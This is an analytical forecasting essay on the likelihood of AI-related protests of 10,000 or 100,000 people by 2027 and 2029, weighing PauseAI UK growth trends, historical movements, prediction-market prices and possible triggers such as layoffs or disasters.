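A series of record turnouts is also misleading because it can never fall. A group that holds many protests of varying size will keep setting records for a while, even if its average turnout stays the same. London's two records leave out San Francisco, where Torrez counted about two dozen protesters in September. Two months later, more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic on the day its shares began trading, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying'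 Prospect of AI* (2026). They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. That is an encouraging turnout for a working day, but smaller than the city's Saturday marches earlier in the year.

Turnout also depends on how hard the organisers work. Miller wrote that a February 2025 protest fell below the trend because he was busy and put much less effort into it. When he wrote this, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably came to events. A march of 10,000 would need far more organisers, or partners who have them.

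PauseAI UK expects growth to continue because it thinks the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. So far, only the few people who need the least evidence are convinced. As AI improves, the evidence should start to convince people nearer the middle of the curve, where there are more of them, so each step should convince more people than the last. General concern about AI in American polls has barely changed since 2023, which counts against this theory, though the people who were already worried may have become more determined.

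Trazzi gave a 50% chance that protests would keep doubling in size. They would reach 10,000 people before 2030 if they doubled every five or seven months, but not if they doubled every year. This method therefore suggests about a 40% chance of an AI risk protest that large.

### What the historical cases suggest

Both nuclear accidents in the historical comparison led to crowds of 10,000 within weeks. Among the five cases without a physical disaster, only the nuclear freeze campaign and the school climate strikes drew crowds that large. Two out of five is too high a base rate because successful movements are easier to remember. A more realistic figure might be 15%, though any correction is a guess.

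The chance of a large protest depends heavily on the chance of an AI disaster that is serious but leaves people able to protest. Two campaigners, Miller and Trazzi, put the chance of such a disaster at 30% and 10% respectively. Suppose a protest of 10,000 people has an 80% chance of happening if there is such a disaster and a 15% chance if there isn't. With Miller's figure, the overall chance of a protest that size is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.15, or about 35%. With Trazzi's, it is about 22%.

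All four successful movements later drew crowds of 100,000 by at least one estimate, most within about two years. But people remember them partly because they became so big. If one in three movements that reach 10,000 people later reaches 100,000, the historical cases suggest a 7% to 12% chance of an AI risk protest of that size.

### What the old market prices imply now

In December 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 74% chance of an anti-AI protest of 100,000 people before 2030, and a 20% chance of one against artificial general intelligence. Almost a year has passed without either. If the chance is the same every year, the chance of no such anti-AI protest rises from 26% over four years to 0.26^(3/4), or 36%, over the remaining three, which leaves a 64% chance of one. The same calculation reduces the 20% to about 15%.

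The second figure fits the growth and historical estimates, but the first is far above them. Thin trading and loose rules may explain part of the gap. A 64% chance would make sense only if an organisation much larger than any AI group were likely to take up the issue.

### Whether a bigger movement could supply the crowd

One such organisation, the "No Kings" movement, held a rally against Donald Trump on Boston Common on 28 March 2026. The organisers estimated from aerial footage that 180,000 people came, nearly double what they had expected, according to GBH News (2026). Even a third of that number would be six times the 10,000 people that make a protest large. Massachusetts' governor and one of its senators spoke, and the Dropkick Murphys, a well-known Boston band, played.

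The "No Kings" protest on Boston Common was one of more than 3,100 events registered in all 50 states (Mazumdaru and Oelofse, 2026, *'No Kings' protests*). A march about AI that drew one in 18 of the people the organisers counted there would have been the largest AI protest ever held.

"No Kings" was also the third such day in ten months, so the organisers had lists of people who had recently marched. Those people came to oppose a president, so AI groups can't get them to turn out just by asking. A future rally might include some placards about AI without being an anti-AI protest.

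Large crowds in many cities also don't guarantee a large one in Washington. A photo caption in Mazumdaru and Oelofse's article describes "hundreds" marching past the Lincoln Memorial, though that may be only part of the crowd. People have less reason to travel to the capital when a movement encourages them to protest near home.

Outside the United States, AI has already contributed to protests much larger than any protest against AI. Berglund (2026), in *I study mass protests*, describes an international wave of protests led by young people. Its main cause was the cost of living, but Berglund also blames AI for removing entry-level jobs and says worsening job prospects were central to the protests in India. Tens of thousands of people there defied a ban on marching to parliament in July, according to *Swelling student protests rattle India’s far-right government* (World Socialist Web Site,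 2026), which is sympathetic to the protesters.

Global News' *What is India’s Gen Z ‘Cockroach’ movement challenging Modi?* (2026) reports that the Indian protests began over leaked entrance exams for medical colleges and government jobs, so they don't count as anti-AI protests. But the anger over exams is related to worries about AI and jobs, because when fewer companies hire graduates, competition for secure government posts gets fiercer and cheating in the exams matters more. CNA's *India’s student protests exposed deeper anxieties over education and jobs* (2026) also connects the protests to the way AI is changing work. If the next such movement made AI its main target, the first large anti-AI protest could take place in Delhi, without any of the groups that now campaign against AI being involved.

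### Plans for 2027

MIRI's march in Washington is unlikely to happen in 2027, because MIRI is still waiting for 100,000 pledges.

Pull the Plug has tried hardest to organise on a national scale. It advertised the London march of 5 December 2026 as "a major national demonstration" and let supporters book buses at whatever price they could afford. Hundreds of people came, far fewer than most people would expect at a major national demonstration.

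The north Devon group gives a rough idea of how many local opponents will travel to a march. One of its campaigners told Socialist Worker that hundreds of people had joined public meetings about the data centre there, and 35 took the coach to London. If 300 people had attended the meetings, about one in nine made the trip. It would take 286 groups of 35 to reach 10,000 people. The United States had 833 groups opposing data centres in March 2026, but most of them are much further from Washington than Devon is from London.

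It is unclear whether any big union, church or political party will lead an AI march in 2027. Unions care about AI, but they can press their demands without marching. *防堵AI引爆科技業裁員潮 印度勞工團體促立專法保障* (林, 2026) reports that NITES, an Indian technology workers' union, asked the government in November to make companies disclose layoffs caused by AI, give notice and severance pay, and provide retraining that leads to results. The union wants the government, employers and workers' representatives to negotiate. A union in that position might call a march if the talks failed.

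### What would make a large protest more likely

Visible job losses would do most to raise the odds of a big anti-AI protest. Many more people worry about work than about extinction, and unions already know how to organise workers. The losses would have to be sudden and clearly connected to AI, because a slow fall in hiring leaves no laid-off workers to protest. A recession that prompted companies to replace office workers with AI could cause such losses. Layoffs would do less to bring about a large protest over AI risk, although some people who protested about jobs might later join one.

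A deadly incident would help both kinds. Miller told Foot that he could imagine a swarm of AI agents taking down power plants or compromising the banking system. After such an incident, PauseAI UK plans to announce a march immediately and have volunteers spread the sign-up page. Its most ambitious scenario ends with a million people in Westminster. Trazzi pointed out that a million is about 100 times what the group's own growth rate would produce by early 2029. He put the chance of the whole scenario, including a government response, at about 0.5%. Miller thought this was misleading because it multiplied the probabilities as if they were independent, when a catastrophe would make the government much more likely to respond.

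The size of a protest would also depend on the type of incident that prompted it. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. A massacre by a malfunctioning weapon might therefore draw a larger crowd than an equally deadly failure in a hospital or power grid, and it would give peace groups and churches a reason to take part.

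A famous leader could make up for some of the movement's weak organisation, but fame alone isn't enough. IBTimes UK's *King Charles Meets AI Leaders, Saying Humanity Is 'Anxiously' Seeking Reassurance* (2026) describes the king asking AI leaders in September to reassure the public. His request gave the issue prestige, but a British monarch can't lead a protest march. A popular musician or union leader who invited followers to a march at a set time and place would help organisers much more.

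Protesters would also find it easier to draw a large crowd if there were a decision they could influence. Japan's antinuclear crowds grew rapidly around the government's decision to restart two reactors. In Britain, PauseAI UK has been working on amendments to a cyber security bill. Under one of them, the government's AI Security Institute would be told about cyberattacks that use AI in new ways. That may be worthwhile, but few people would travel to London to march for it. A vote in Parliament or Congress on whether to pause frontier AI would be a far better occasion for a march.

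Opponents of data centres could also join marches against AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared* that the billionaire Mark Cuban thinks data centres have become "a proxy for the hate towards AI" and towards the concentration of wealth. If he is right, a national campaign against AI could recruit from hundreds of existing groups. But he probably exaggerates, because polls suggest that attitudes to data centres are largely separate from attitudes to AI. Many opponents would also lose interest once their own town was safe.

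### What would make one less likely

Government action could remove the reason to march. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than 70 British parliamentarians had pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence. Burnham's deputy told the unions' annual congress that the government was ready to work with international partners. If the government opened negotiations on a treaty, many worried people would probably feel that somebody was dealing with the problem. Broken promises could instead give campaigners another reason to protest.

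AI companies could also adopt parts of the protesters' message. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for governments to intervene in the pace of AI development. A march is harder to organise against a company whose chief executive appears to agree with the demand, even if the company does not change how it develops AI.

A more ordinary danger is that people who signed up in September may lose interest as the news fades. Protest groups can also run out of money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, and earlier in 2026 it had funding only until the end of June. It survived, but an organisation that small could lose a year's growth if two or three people left.

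PauseAI UK's budget also counts against the claim that the protests are artificial, because it is very small for an operation meant to manufacture a mass movement. Eastman called the panic of September "manufactured", and other sceptics told Foot that the warnings might be a marketing ploy by AI companies. Miller said this suspicion was understandable but wrong. A better sceptical argument is that media attention makes the movement look larger than it is. Millions of people saw the warnings in September, but only two dozen came to the San Francisco rally nine days later.

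Repression is unlikely to stop legal marches in Britain or the United States. Police watched the London march of 5 December and had made no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to Mills. In India the authorities banned the march on parliament and the police used force, but tens of thousands came anyway. A ban would probably deter a small movement more, because each protester is easier to identify and arrest.

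### Estimates for 2027 and 2029

The growth method suggests about a 40% chance of an AI risk protest of 10,000 people by the end of 2029, and the historical cases suggest 22% to 35%. The average is slightly above 30%, but the historical cases probably understate the chance of a shock, because AI may change more in three years than nuclear power or food did in ten. A reasonable estimate is therefore 35%.

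There is perhaps a 40% chance of a large protest against some other aspect of AI, most likely its effect on jobs. This estimate is less certain because such a protest would depend on organisations that have not yet made AI a priority. If the two kinds of protest were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.60, or 61%. A single shock could cause both, which lowers that chance slightly, to about 60%.

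The table gives a best estimate for each case, followed by a range a reasonable person could defend. Each estimate is for a single gathering in one place on one day, anywhere in the world.

| Protest | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk, 10,000 people | 10% (5–20%) | 35% (20–50%) |
| AI risk, 100,000 people | 2% (1–5%) | 10% (4–20%) |
| Any anti-AI protest, 10,000 people | 25% (15–40%) | 60% (40–75%) |
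| Any anti-AI protest, 100,000 people | 5% (2–10%) | 25% (12–45%) |

The figures for 2027 are low because even the fastest growth in the London table doesn't lead to a protest of 10,000 people until December of that year. Reaching that size sooner would require a disaster, a wave of layoffs or a much larger partner organisation. The 25% estimate for an anti-AI protest of 100,000 by the end of 2029 is well below the 64% implied by the old market price, because play-money bets by a few traders are weak evidence that a big organisation will adopt the cause.

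Forecasts for Washington alone should be much lower, perhaps a third of the worldwide figures, because the largest AI risk marches have been in London and the largest protests over jobs have also been outside the United States. AI 2027 predicted that 10,000 people would protest against AI in Washington in 2026. The chance that this will happen in the last 25 days of the year is well below 1%.
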